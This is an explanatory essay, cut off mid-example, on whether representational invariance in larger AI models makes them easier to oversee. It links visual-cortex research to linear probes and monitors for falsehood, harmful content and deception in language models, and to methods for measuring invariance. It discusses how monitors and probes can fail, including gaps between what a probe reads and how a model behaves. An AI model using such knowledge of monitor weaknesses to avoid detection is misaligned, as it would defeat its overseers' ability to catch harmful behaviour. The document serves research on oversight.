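# Does growing representational invariance with scale make advanced AI models easier to oversee?

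## What invariance is and how the visual system builds it

Representational invariance means that an internal representation stays stable when the input changes but some property of interest does not. A person recognises a friend from the front, in profile and in poor light, so the brain must somehow treat these views as equivalent. Artificial neural networks also form internal representations, which researchers try to read in order to oversee advanced AI models. If those representations become more invariant as models get larger, the tools for reading them may work better and remain useful for longer.

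A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output through a series of processing steps called layers. The numbers each layer computes for a given input are its activations. A representation is the pattern of activations that stands for an input or a concept.

Oversight of a model means checking what it does and stepping in when it does something harmful. A model's outputs can mislead, so researchers also read its activations. They often do this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations to predict a property such as falsehood or harmful content. Many probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each activation in the list h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant to get the score w·h + b, and compares that score with a threshold. The weights define a direction, a line in activation space along which a concept can be read off as a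 number. A monitor is a probe, or some other detector, that runs on a model in use and flags behaviour for review.

Suppose a developer trains a probe for false statements on short sentences about geography, then runs it on long legal contracts. The probe will work on the contracts only if falsehood shifts the model's activations in roughly the same direction in both kinds of text. In other words, the model's representation of falsehood must be invariant to the kind of text. Neuroscientists have studied how the brain achieves invariance in vision for more than sixty years.

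### Why invariance needs selectivity

A cell that fires at the same rate for every input is perfectly invariant but useless. Its response stays the same when a face moves from left to right, but also when a teapot replaces the face. The cell lacks selectivity, which measures how well a representation separates inputs that differ in the property of interest. Conversely, a cell that fires only for one exact photograph, and stops firing when the photograph moves slightly, is as selective as possible but almost never useful.

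The second failure matters because an object rarely produces the same pattern on the retina twice. Its position, distance and angle vary, as do the lighting and background. If every encounter produced the same pattern, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) explain in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, the brain could recognize objects by looking up patterns in a list of almost unlimited length. Instead, the visual system has to group all the patterns one object produces without including those produced by other objects. Cauchoix and Crouzet (2013), in *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?*, treat this balance of selectivity and invariance as the hallmark of primate recognition. They also use it to question whether a shortcut around the visual cortex could support recognition, because the cortex has a known way of building both properties and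 nobody has a model of how a shortcut could do so.

Which changes are irrelevant depends on the task. The contrast between ink and paper matters little when reading a word, but it is what someone checks to see whether a printer is running low on ink. Calling a representation "invariant" is therefore incomplete without saying what it is invariant to and what it is selective for. For example, a monitor for deception should ignore the language and tone of a message but still distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

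### Simple cells, complex cells and pooling

In primates, object recognition depends on the ventral visual stream, a chain of areas that runs from the back of the brain along the temporal lobe. Signals from the retina pass through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), and from there to V2, V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT). Each area responds about 10 milliseconds after the one before it, and much of IT is active some 100 milliseconds after an image appears. This leaves little time for signals to travel back and forth between distant areas, and DiCarlo and colleagues' working hypothesis is that rapid recognition runs mostly in one direction, from V1 up to IT.

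Hubel and Wiesel (1962) found the first clue to how tolerance arises by studying single cells in the cat's visual cortex. *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* distinguishes two types. A simple cell responds to an edge or bar of a particular orientation at a particular place, while a complex cell responds to the same orientation over a range of places. On their account, a simple cell is selective because it performs something like a logical AND on its inputs (this point dark and that point bright). A complex cell is invariant to position because it performs something like an OR over simple cells with the same preferred orientation.

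A one-dimensional toy version has a row of six pixels, each dark (0) or bright (1), and five edge detectors. Each detector takes one pair of neighbouring pixels as input and outputs 1 if the left pixel is dark and the right one is bright, and 0 otherwise. A pooling unit then takes the maximum of the five outputs.

| Pixels | Edge detectors | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 0 1 1 1 1 | 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 |
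| 0 0 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |

Between the top two rows, the edge moves by one pixel, which changes the active detector but not the maximum. The unit still distinguishes a dark-to-bright edge from a bright-to-dark edge and from no edge, so it has gained tolerance without losing selectivity. The order of the operations matters because a unit that took the maximum over the raw pixels would output 1 for all four rows, like the useless cell that fires for everything.

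The pooling unit's output doesn't indicate where the edge is, but adding a second unit can restore part of that information. If one unit pools over detectors 1 to 3 and another over detectors 3 to 5, an edge at detector 2 activates only the first unit, an edge at detector 3 activates both, and an edge at detector 4 activates only the second. Neither unit is fully invariant, and together they indicate both the presence of the edge and its rough position.

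Models of the ventral stream repeat this pair of steps at every stage. Cauchoix and Crouzet describe the steps as template matching followed by non-linear pooling. One unit responds to a particular combination of features from the stage below, and another pools the responses to that combination at slightly different positions and sizes. Edges combine into corners and curves, which combine into parts of objects. Such models match human accuracy when people see an image for only an instant. They also reproduce some properties of the recorded cells, though DiCarlo and colleagues admit that nobody could yet predict how a given IT neuron would respond to a new image.

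### What changes between V4 and IT

Late in the stream, neurons respond to fairly complex combinations of features. V4 cells are often tuned to the curvature of an object's boundary and keep that tuning when the object's position, size or colour changes. In one experiment, a typical IT neuron fired strongly to about a tenth of 213 object images, and those images had no obvious feature in common. Most IT neurons therefore respond to many objects, rather than each being an invariant detector of one thing, such as a face or a chair.

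Rust and DiCarlo (2010), in *Selectivity and Tolerance ("Invariance") Both Increase as Visual Information Propagates*, tested whether IT is both more selective and more tolerant than V4, the earlier area, by comparing patterns of activity across populations of neurons in each. To test selectivity, they used natural images and scrambled versions that kept certain image statistics but broke up the combinations of features. The two populations encoded the natural images about equally well, but IT was much more sensitive to the scrambling, as one would expect if its cells respond to conjunctions of features rather than to individual features. To test tolerance, they measured how well each population told objects apart across changes in position, size and context, and IT did better.

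The gain in tolerance had two sources in single neurons. IT neurons changed their firing less when an object moved or changed size, partly because each one responds to a larger region of the visual field. Their responses also ranked objects more consistently within that region. The second does not depend on the first, since a neuron can fire half as much when an object shifts and still fire more for a chair than for a car at every position. DiCarlo and colleagues argue that this stable ranking is the property recognition requires of a single neuron. A simple weighted sum of the responses of a few hundred such IT neurons identifies objects almost perfectly across shifts of 1.5 and 3 degrees of visual angle and across changes in size from a third to three times the original.

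Individual neurons are only partly invariant. In *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* (2017), only about half of the recorded cells showed a significant correlation between their responses to the original objects and to transformed versions. Among those that did, the average correlation ranged from 0.77 to 0.81 across changes in size, position, rotation and viewpoint.

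Selectivity and tolerance also trade off within an area, at least on some measures. Earlier recordings had found that the most selective IT neurons were the least tolerant. Zhivago and Arun (2016), in *Selective IT neurons are selective along many dimensions*, recorded 99 neurons in two monkeys while varying the size, position and orientation of eight silhouettes. The selective neurons changed their firing rate more sharply when a shape changed in size or position, but they preserved their ranking of the shapes better than the less selective neurons did. Whether selective neurons are less tolerant therefore depends on whether tolerance means a constant response or a constant ranking. Across areas, the two properties seem to increase together. Rust and DiCarlo (2012), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance*, found that cells tuned to more complex combinations of features fired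 for fewer images and that more tolerant cells fired for more. The two effects offset each other, so the share of images that drives a typical cell stays about the same from V4 to IT.

### Untangling

If no single cell is an invariant detector, the invariance must lie in the population. DiCarlo and Cox (2007), in *Untangling invariant object recognition*, described this idea geometrically. They treat each neuron's firing rate as one coordinate, so the population's response to an image is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. As a face turns, the point moves. All the views of one face together trace out a curved surface, called a manifold, and a different face traces out another.

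In the retina these surfaces are tangled, like two sheets of paper crumpled into one ball. The surfaces do not touch, so the retina's response still contains the information about which face is present, but no flat plane can separate them. In IT the surfaces are flatter and further apart, so a flat plane can separate them. Linear classifiers separate data with such a plane, so DiCarlo and Cox use them to measure how far each stage has untangled its objects. A linear classifier could identify an object's category from about 200 IT neurons despite changes in position and size. More powerful, non-linear classifiers did hardly any better, and the same linear method failed on a simulated V1 population of equal size.

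Each stage of the stream works only from the output of the previous one, so it can change the format of the information about the image but can't add to it. Training a linear probe on a layer of a neural network is the same test, and the results should be interpreted the same way. If a probe fails at an early layer, the information may still be there in a format that a linear probe can't decode.

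There is more than one way to untangle. DiCarlo and Cox simulated two versions of IT, each of which separated a pair of faces. In the textbook version every neuron was selective for identity and entirely indifferent to pose, position and size. Each face's surface then collapsed to a point, and everything about the image except identity was gone. In the other version each neuron had only limited tolerance, like the overlapping pooling units above. The surfaces became flat and lined up with each other, so that one cut through the space gave the identity of the face and a different cut gave its pose. They argued that real IT resembles the second version, and that the limited tolerance of its neurons is an advantage. (The simulation shows that such a code would work. It does not show how to get there from real images, because they assigned the IT-like responses by hand.)

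Later recordings in macaques supported the argument. The experimenters used 5,760 images of 64 objects, such as animals, boats, chairs and faces, varying position, size and pose at random and placing the objects on unrelated photographs. They trained simple decoders to recover each object's category, position, size and pose. The decoders recovered every property they tested better from IT than from earlier areas, including position, even though IT cells are much less sensitive to position than V1 cells. An artificial network showed the same pattern. Although it was trained only to name categories, its top hidden layer was the best layer for decoding all the other properties.

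So a representation can support an invariant readout of identity without discarding other information. It keeps the variables separate, and a decoder with the right weights can extract one and ignore the rest. This kind of invariance is better for oversight. If a layer kept only the topic of a request and discarded who was asking and why, no monitor could recover that information from that layer.

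### An invariant reading from cells that are not invariant

Lee, Majaj and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of a contrast-invariant representation of naturalistic texture in macaque visual cortex*, show how the separation can work. They recorded from 58 sites in V1, 120 in V2 and 108 in V4 in two awake macaques. Each site was an electrode that picked up several neurons at once. The monkeys viewed two types of synthetic texture, each at seven contrasts. "Naturalistic" textures contained the edges, lines and contours of a photograph, while "noise" textures matched the photograph's orientations and spatial frequencies but lacked that structure. People can tell the two types apart even when the naturalistic texture has low contrast and the noise has high contrast.

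Single sites could not reliably distinguish naturalistic textures from noise when contrast varied. Even in V4, where sites on average responded more to naturalistic textures, contrast had such a strong effect that high-contrast noise could evoke a stronger response than a low-contrast naturalistic texture. A linear classifier on groups of 32 sites did little better at first, although its training data covered all contrasts. Lee and colleagues scored it on the hard cases, where the naturalistic texture had the lower contrast. Their score, d′, is the distance between two sets of responses in units of their spread. Zero is chance, and a negative value means that the classifier consistently gets the answer backwards.

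| Area | d′ before removing contrast | d′ after removing contrast |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| V2 | −0.79 | 0.45 |
| V4 | −0.25 | 1.6 |

The remedy was to train another classifier to read contrast, then subtract from the texture classifier's weights the part that lay along the contrast direction. An example with two imaginary cells shows why this helps. Let c be contrast, and let t be 1 for a naturalistic texture and 0 for noise. Cell A fires at c + t and cell B at c. For high-contrast noise (c = 4, t = 0), the responses are A = 4 and B = 4. For a low-contrast naturalistic texture (c = 1, t = 1), they are A = 2 and B = 1. A classifier that relies on cell A, with weights (1, 0), wrongly gives the noise the higher score. Raising the contrast raises both cells equally, so the contrast direction is (1, 1). The part of (1, 0) that lies along this direction is (½, ½), and subtracting it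 leaves (½, −½). The new score is (A − B)/2, which equals t/2 at every contrast, so the noise scores 0 and the naturalistic texture scores 0.5.

If both cells had fired at c + t, the new score would always be zero, and no choice of weights could have separated the two variables. The method therefore needs cells that differ in their tuning. Lee and colleagues checked this by drawing many groups of eight sites. In all three areas, the best predictor of a contrast-invariant reading was how widely the sites in a group varied in their selectivity for texture. V4 had the most variety and the best result. However, the new classifier did worse when the naturalistic texture also had the higher contrast, because it could no longer use contrast as a shortcut.

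The V1 score of 1.2 is suspect. V1 hardly distinguishes the two types of texture, and the classifier had instead picked up a burst of activity at the onset of high-contrast noise. It therefore labelled faint images as naturalistic, which was correct in the hard cases because the faint image there was always the naturalistic one. The score collapsed when Lee and colleagues removed contrast. A probe on a language model can also score misleadingly well if a nuisance variable happens to correlate with the answer in the test.

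### Where tolerance comes from

Wiring alone may not account for all of this tolerance, and DiCarlo and colleagues propose that the visual system learns much of it from the timing of images. Images that arrive close together usually show the same object, so a cell that learns to respond alike to successive images will become tolerant to whatever tends to change between them. Eye movements alone supply about 100 million shifted images per year. In experiments that support the proposal, researchers artificially changed which objects followed each other across positions or sizes, and IT neurons lost existing tolerance and acquired new tolerance to match the altered sequences.

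If objects persist during a film and higher visual areas are more tolerant of their movements, responses in those areas should change more slowly than in lower ones. In *Temporal stability of stimulus representation increases along rodent visual cortical hierarchies*, Piasini, Soltuzu and colleagues (2021) showed films to anaesthetised rats and recorded 294 neurons in V1 and three higher areas. Population responses in the higher areas had timescales about 56 milliseconds longer than in V1, with no significant difference among the three. The trend was stronger in existing recordings from running mice, weaker when the mice kept still, and absent in awake rats whose bodies were restrained. Part of the slowness came from the cells' own dynamics rather than the film, so stable activity is only indirect evidence of an invariant representation.

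### Depth is not scale

All of these experiments compare stages of processing within one visual system. V1, V4 and IT correspond to an early, a middle and a late layer of a single network, so they differ in depth. The question about AI concerns scale, meaning the number of parameters in a model together with the training data and computing power that usually grow with it. The late layers of a small network may well be more invariant than its early ones, but that would not show how they compare with the late layers of a network a hundred times larger. The macaque studies did not make the closest biological comparison, which would be between the IT cortex of a small-brained primate and that of a large-brained one, using the same images and the same number of neurons.

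Depth and scale overlap because larger models often have more layers. If tolerance comes from experience, more training data might also build more of it. These are reasons to run the comparison across model sizes, but we can't predict the result from them.

The experiments also leave open whether a readout from one system would work on another. Lee and colleagues recorded from each monkey in four sessions, but did not combine the sessions because they could not be sure that an electrode was recording the same neurons each day. An overseer who uses an old model's probe on a newly trained model faces a harder version of this problem, because the new model's units may not correspond to the old one's at all.

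## The claim that larger models are easier to oversee, step by step

If a probe's weights are useless on a newly trained model, the overseer must start again with each model generation. People hope that scale will remove much of this work. They often state this as a single claim, but it depends on at least five, and on some agreement about what "easier" means.

### What counts as easier

One measure of how easy a new model is to oversee is the number of labelled examples an overseer needs to bring a probe up to a fixed standard on it. If the probe for false statements took 5,000 labelled sentences on the old model and takes 200 on the new one, the new model is easier to oversee by this measure.

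Another measure is the share of harmful cases that a monitor misses at a fixed false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases it flags. The rate has to be fixed because a monitor could otherwise avoid missing any harmful cases by flagging everything. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million harmless requests a day would send 10,000 of them to reviewers. Researchers more often report AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one (50% is guessing), but monitors with the same AUROC can miss very different shares of harmful cases. Suppose one monitor scores 90% of harmful cases above every harmless case and the other 10% below every harmless case. A second monitor scores every harmful case above 90% of the harmless ones and below the rest. Both have an AUROC of 90%, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, the first misses 10% of the harmful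 cases and the second misses all of them.

The last measure is how many findings about the old model someone must retest on the new one. That number probably won't fall to zero. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tracked probe accuracy during a model's training and concludes that anyone monitoring a model with probes must validate them against its behaviour after updates.

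All three comparisons must use the same tasks for the small and large models. A large model can be easier to read on any given task and still be harder to oversee overall, because it can do many more things.

### Five premises

| Premise | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| 1. Larger models form more invariant concepts. | Within one model family, rewording or translating a text shifts the representation of a concept as much in large models as in small ones, at equal selectivity. |
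| 2. These concepts match ones humans use. | The concepts are stable, but people who know a concept's label can't predict which new inputs will activate it. |
| 3. Different models form them in compatible ways. | No simple map, fitted on inputs that both models have processed, carries a concept from one model to the other on new inputs. |
| 4. A probe can read them on inputs and models it was not trained on. | The old probe fails on a new kind of text or a new model, while a freshly trained probe succeeds there. |
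| 5. The model acts on what the probe reads. | Changing what the probe reads leaves the model's behaviour as it was, or the behaviour contradicts the reading. |

The fourth row needs the fresh probe because without it a failure could simply mean that the new model lacks the concept. The third row has a similar problem. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes two systems that are identical except that one has a colour camera and the other a black-and-white one. If only the first forms a concept of blue, few people would count that against convergence, since the second never had the chance to learn it. A fair test therefore has to compare models that could both have learned the concept, and a defender of premise 3 should say in advance which models those are.

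### The valley of confused abstractions

Chris Olah, who in 2019 led a team at OpenAI studying what neural networks compute internally, made a conjecture that joins premises 1 and 2. Evan Hubinger's *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) presents it as a curve of interpretability against model strength. Very simple models, such as linear regression, are easy to read because each coefficient has a plain meaning. Somewhat stronger models are hard to read because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused approximations instead. This dip in the curve is the "valley of confused abstractions". Still stronger models have room for crisp concepts that people recognise. Around human level, interpretability starts to fall again as the concepts, though still crisp, become increasingly alien.

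Hubinger's example compares two image classifiers, AlexNet and the stronger InceptionV1. Olah found InceptionV1 more interpretable. This is weak evidence that larger models are easier to interpret, because InceptionV1 has roughly a twelfth as many parameters as AlexNet.

Olah commented under the post that it was "a pretty accurate description" of his views. He qualified the last part of the curve, saying he expected alien concepts to be very useful to anyone who could absorb them but to take more and more effort to understand. In a review of the post, Daniel Filan objected that the concepts a network uses may be easy to understand but hard to recover from the network. He pointed out that human concepts are easy for humans, yet neuroscientists struggle to recover them from the brain's wiring.

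Olah was more cautious in a later discussion, *Is the "Valley of Confused Abstractions" real?*. He had drawn the graph from a vague intuition for a talk in about 2017, and didn't think people should take it too seriously. He still saw some trend in vision models. A classifier of handwritten digits with no hidden layer is easy to understand, one with a single hidden layer is very hard, and large convolutional ones are perhaps slightly easier. AlexNet is easier still, and InceptionV1 easier than AlexNet. These observations weren't systematic, and lack of capacity was only one possible explanation for them. The weaker models may have overfitted their data, or they may have had more superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by having features share units. The pattern might also be peculiar to vision.

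In the exchange that prompted the discussion, Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, said that language models with a single layer are easier to interpret than large ones, "completely unlike images". The post's author had expected that a model like GPT-2, an early and fairly small language model, might be too weak to represent "cheese" and "fromage" as the same thing, and that a larger one would merge them into one crisp concept (premise 1, applied to a change of language). The one-layer models could then be on the easy slope before the valley, with the large ones still inside it. This would reconcile the curve with Nanda's observation, but unless someone specifies where the valley ends, any large model that proves hard to interpret can be placed in it.

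A commenter defended the curve differently, suggesting that it may describe the amount of capability people can understand rather than the share. Suppose a tiny model can do ten things and researchers understand nine of them, while a large model can do a thousand and they understand two hundred. They understand more things in the large model, but the share has fallen from 90% to 20%. Nanda's observation and Olah's curve could then both be right. That still leaves an overseer with a serious problem, since harm can come from any of the eight hundred things that nobody understands. The larger amount understood helps most when the overseer cares about one particular concept, such as deception, and that concept is among the two hundred.

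### Natural abstractions

Premises 2 and 3 have a second source in the natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth divided into three sub-claims in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). The first is that the physical world allows short summaries. A gear consists of a huge number of atoms, but one needs only its angle of rotation to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language, which gives premise 2. The third is that a wide variety of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries, which gives premise 3. Wentworth regarded the hypothesis as ultimately empirical and proposed testing it by computing the summaries in simulated environments, then checking whether people recognise them and whether trained models learn them.

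The theory now includes a theorem about translation between two learners, from Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents* (2025). It concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Alice's variable, Λ, satisfies *mediation* if X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that Λ accounts for everything they have in common. It satisfies *redundancy* if it can be worked out from either observation alone, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. A variable that satisfies both is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is an example, where X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two well-separated portions. The temperature can be worked out from either portion, and once it is known, knowing the details of one doesn't help predict the details of the other.

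The theorem assumes that both agents' variables satisfy mediation. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is, if and only if hers is also redundant. Redundancy is sufficient because mediation means Bob's variable must contain all the information X₁ and X₂ share. Alice's variable can be recovered from either observation, so it is part of that shared information, and Bob's variable must determine it. Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use X₁ itself as his variable, which trivially satisfies mediation. Alice's variable must then be recoverable from X₁ alone, and the same argument applies to X₂.

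This is encouraging for an overseer, but it relies on strong assumptions. Alice and Bob are assumed to make the same predictions, whereas developers usually replace a model because the new one predicts better. The result also depends on how one divides the world into observations. In *Natural Abstractions*, Jenner, Lang and Chan (2023) give the example of two particles that are always either both at positive positions or both at negative ones. Each position reveals the sign of the other, so the sign is redundant. The redundancy disappears if one instead describes the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles.

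The evidence for convergence between models is more complicated than first reported, according to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026). Margot Stakenborg offers a simpler explanation for any convergence in *An Ontology of Representations* (2026), arguing that models resemble each other because they learn from the same human photographs and text. If she is right, premises 2 and 3 may hold for every model trained that way and fail for one trained differently. An overseer could then rely on them from one generation to the next only while the training recipe stayed much the same.

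### Why no premise follows from the one before

Premise 1 holds but premise 2 fails in the part of Olah's curve beyond human level, where concepts are crisp but alien. Jenner and colleagues describe a simpler case, in which a system could track a weighted sum of a gear's speed and its temperature. That sum is invariant to changes in the light, the camera angle and the paint, but no mechanic uses it as a concept.

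A match with human concepts can also be shallow. Image classifiers mostly agree with people about what is an apple, as *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026) notes, but a change that people barely notice can make a classifier label an apple a toaster. Researchers reduced the problem by training classifiers on several resolutions of each image at once and requiring consistent answers. The alterations that still fooled these classifiers made sense to people. One that turned a cloud into a mountain, for example, added a dark outline and reused the white of the cloud as snow. So the right invariance did bring the classifiers' concepts closer to human ones, but the researchers had to build it in.

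Premise 3 does not follow from premise 2 because two models can represent the same human concept in forms that no practical method can translate between. Jenner and colleagues give the extreme case of a one-way permutation, a scrambling that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. If one model stores a value and another stores its scrambled version, both contain all the information, but nobody can read the value from the second. Training is unlikely to produce anything this extreme, since a model's own later layers have to use its concepts, but a much milder scrambling would defeat a linear probe. The theorem about Alice and Bob doesn't rule this out, because "a function of Bob's variable" can be any function. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) acknowledges that the theory covers what information gets passed on but "says a lot less about how to represent it".

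A simple map between two models' representations does not by itself make a probe built for one model work on the other. Suppose models A and B have two units each. In A, the first unit tracks whether a sentence is false and the second tracks its length. In B, the units are the other way round. Swapping the units turns one model into the other, but a probe with weights (1, 0), which reads falsehood in A, reads length in B. Somebody has to find the swap and check it before using the probe to detect falsehood in B.

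Premise 4 can also fail within a single model on new inputs, if the probe has learned a cue that merely accompanied the concept in training. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) points out that a probe for grammatical categories may be recognising particular words. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that when models wrote free-form answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness on new material at least as well as probes on the activations.

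The same researchers report the clearest case in which premise 4 holds but premise 5 fails. They gave a model with 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 logical conclusions to check. Half were valid, and half had been made invalid by one change of meaning. The model answered "yes" every time, but a linear probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 96%, on logical structures absent from the probe's training. Most of that information also reached the output. The gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" ranked the conclusions with an AUROC of 89%, but every gap fell on the "yes" side of the decision threshold. Moving that threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

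Scale improved the probe's readings more reliably than the model's answers. Between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC rose from 96.4% to 98.9%, but accuracy in free answers fell from 93.2% at 4 billion to 84.8% at 8 billion, because 113 of the larger model's answers contained neither "yes" nor "no". When Villuri and colleagues made the models choose between the two words, accuracy rose steadily with size. A gap between probe and behaviour can persist in larger models for other reasons. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tested whether models track who does what in sentences such as "Ann promised Bob to leave", where Ann is the one who leaves. At 14 billion parameters, a probe scored 1.000 and the model's behaviour scored 0.792.

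Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, found a similar gap in a medical setting, where mistakes are dangerous. Physicians labelled 400 patient cases, 144 of them as hazards. A 7-billion-parameter model's answers caught 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe on its activations reached an AUROC of 98.2%. Some of that score may come from differences between invented and real cases. Physicians had made up 132 of the hazards, whereas most of the harmless cases were real patient messages, so a probe that only told the two sources apart would score about 83%. Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the model by pushing its activations along a direction that separated caught hazards from missed ones. At the highest strength, this fixed 19 of the 79 misses but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong.

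They also tested Steerling, a model designed to compute through labelled human concepts. Changing the concepts associated with a hazard worked no better than changing concepts at random, even though *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that interpretability measures improve with computing power in models of this design.

How much this weakens the case for easier oversight depends on what the overseer is trying to do. An overseer who wants to catch dangerous patient messages can run the probe and ignore the model's answer, without relying on premise 5. The premise is necessary for predicting or changing what the model will do. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that editing a representation did not reliably steer an agent, even though a probe could read from it how decisively the agent would act. Detecting deception is harder because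 a model that writes dialogue for a liar in a novel may represent each line as false without deceiving anyone. A probe for falsehood would then flag the dialogue as well as real lies.

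## How to measure invariance inside a model

Anyone who wants to test premise 1, that larger models form more invariant concepts, first needs a way to measure invariance in a single model. Take falsehood again. If a model represents it in the same way in English and French, translating a false sentence should leave the readout of falsehood unchanged. Checking this takes six steps:

1. Name the property (falsehood) and the change it should survive (translation). Other changes worth testing are a different script, a rewording, a new format such as multiple choice, and different surrounding text.
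2. Build pairs of inputs that differ in that change and, as far as possible, in nothing else.
3. Choose the layer and the place in the text at which to read the activations.
4. Score the stability of the representation.
5. Compare the score with a baseline from unrelated inputs.
6. Test whether the model uses what the score measures.

*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2025) defines perfect invariance as f(t(x)) = f(x), where f is the representation, x is an input and t is any change that preserves the concept. Real models meet this condition only partly, so invariance scores measure how closely they meet it.

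### Matched inputs, tokens and layers

Serbian is unusually well suited to the second step because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a fixed rule converts between them without changing a word. Translating a sentence into French, by contrast, changes its words, grammar, length and often its tone. *One Language, Two Scripts* (Karne, 2026) used Serbian to test Google's Gemma models on 30 short sentences, each with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The two scripts share no tokens, so shared tokens can't explain any similarity between the two versions of a sentence. Karne also checked that the versions had similar numbers of tokens, and that the remaining differences in number did not predict the similarity scores.

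Each layer produces a separate list of activations for every token, so a researcher has to pick one token or average over all of them. The usual score for comparing two lists of activations, a and b, is cosine similarity, which is a·b divided by the product of their magnitudes. It is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles (orthogonal). This score can mislead when activations are averaged, because it rises with the length of the texts, whatever they are about, according to *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026).

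Averaging activations over tokens can make unrelated texts look more similar the longer they are. Suppose each token's activations are the sum of a shared vector of length 1 and its own unrelated deviation of length 2. Averaging over n tokens keeps the shared vector but shrinks the deviation to 2/√n, so the cosine between two unrelated texts is about 1/(1 + 4/n). The cosine is 0.50 for texts of four tokens and 0.94 for texts of 64. Karne instead used the last token's activations, which in these models are the only ones computed from the whole text.

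The choice of layer matters too. Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, left out the first and last layers. The first mostly reflects the fixed encoding of each token, and the last is close to the choice of the next word. They divided the rest into lower, middle and higher blocks and scored each block separately.

### The similarity gap

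The simplest score is the average similarity of inputs with the same meaning minus the average similarity of inputs with different meanings:

similarity gap = mean cos(h(x), h(t(x))) − mean cos(h(x), h(y))

Here h(x) is the list of activations for x, t(x) is x after the change, and y is an unrelated input. Suppose model A has a similarity score of 0.80 for translations and 0.75 for unrelated sentences, a gap of 0.05, while model B scores 0.70 and 0.42, a gap of 0.28. Model B is better because model A, despite its higher raw similarity, barely distinguishes a translation from an unrelated sentence, so it has tolerance but little selectivity.

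Karne compared activations through a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses them as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. He scored each pair of sentences by dividing the number of features active for both by the number active for either. Paraphrases in Latin script scored 0.50 in the largest Gemma model and 0.60 in the smallest. But the gap between paraphrases and unrelated sentences was wider in the largest model (0.29 against 0.10), because unrelated sentences scored much lower there. Averaged over all five models, the same sentence in the two scripts scored 0.58, and unrelated sentences in different scripts scored 0.28.

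A stricter baseline uses unrelated sentences in the same language. The gap is then positive only if sentences with the same meaning in different languages are closer to each other than unrelated sentences in the same language. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) reports a correlation above 0.95 between a score of this kind and models' accuracy across languages.

The gap is misleading when all of a model's activations point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, list six representative models in which the average cosine between randomly chosen activations ranged from 0.86 to 0.99. At 0.99, even a perfectly invariant model can't have a gap above 0.01, so its raw gap can't be compared fairly with another model's. *Code-Switching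 Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to estimate the baseline b separately for each model and layer, subtract it from the same-meaning score s, and divide by the largest possible gap, giving (s − b)/(1 − b). A same-meaning score of 0.997 over a baseline of 0.99 then becomes 0.7 instead of 0.007. Models A and B above get 0.20 and 0.48.

Another remedy is to subtract the average activation from each vector before comparing them. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves two vectors that point in opposite directions.

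Anisotropy also distorts scores that don't use cosines. Holmström and colleagues tested one that keeps only the directions with the most variation. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, which was trained on mostly English text, both scored 0.03 for sharing between languages. Yet XGLM was much better at applying skills learned in English to other languages (0.55 against 0.41 on average). On a score based on each token's nearest neighbours, using every direction, XGLM got 0.44 and OPT got 0.15.

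### Cross-condition generalization

Cosine similarity compares whole activations, but a probe only relies on one direction staying stable. If a layer stores language and falsehood along separate directions, as monkey IT cortex does with position and identity, translating the input may change the activations a lot without changing the probe's reading of falsehood. The similarity gap would then understate how useful that layer is to an overseer.

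Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, defined two measures that deal with this. For cross-condition generalization, a researcher trains a linear classifier in some conditions and tests it in others, then averages over the possible splits. With two languages, that is

½ × (accuracy trained on English and tested on French + accuracy trained on French and tested on English)

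An ordinary test, which trains and tests on a mixture of both languages, can give a very different answer. Imagine a layer with these two units:

| Sentence | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True, English | 0 | 0 |
| False, English | 1 | 0 |
| True, French | 0 | 0 |
| False, French | 0 | 1 |

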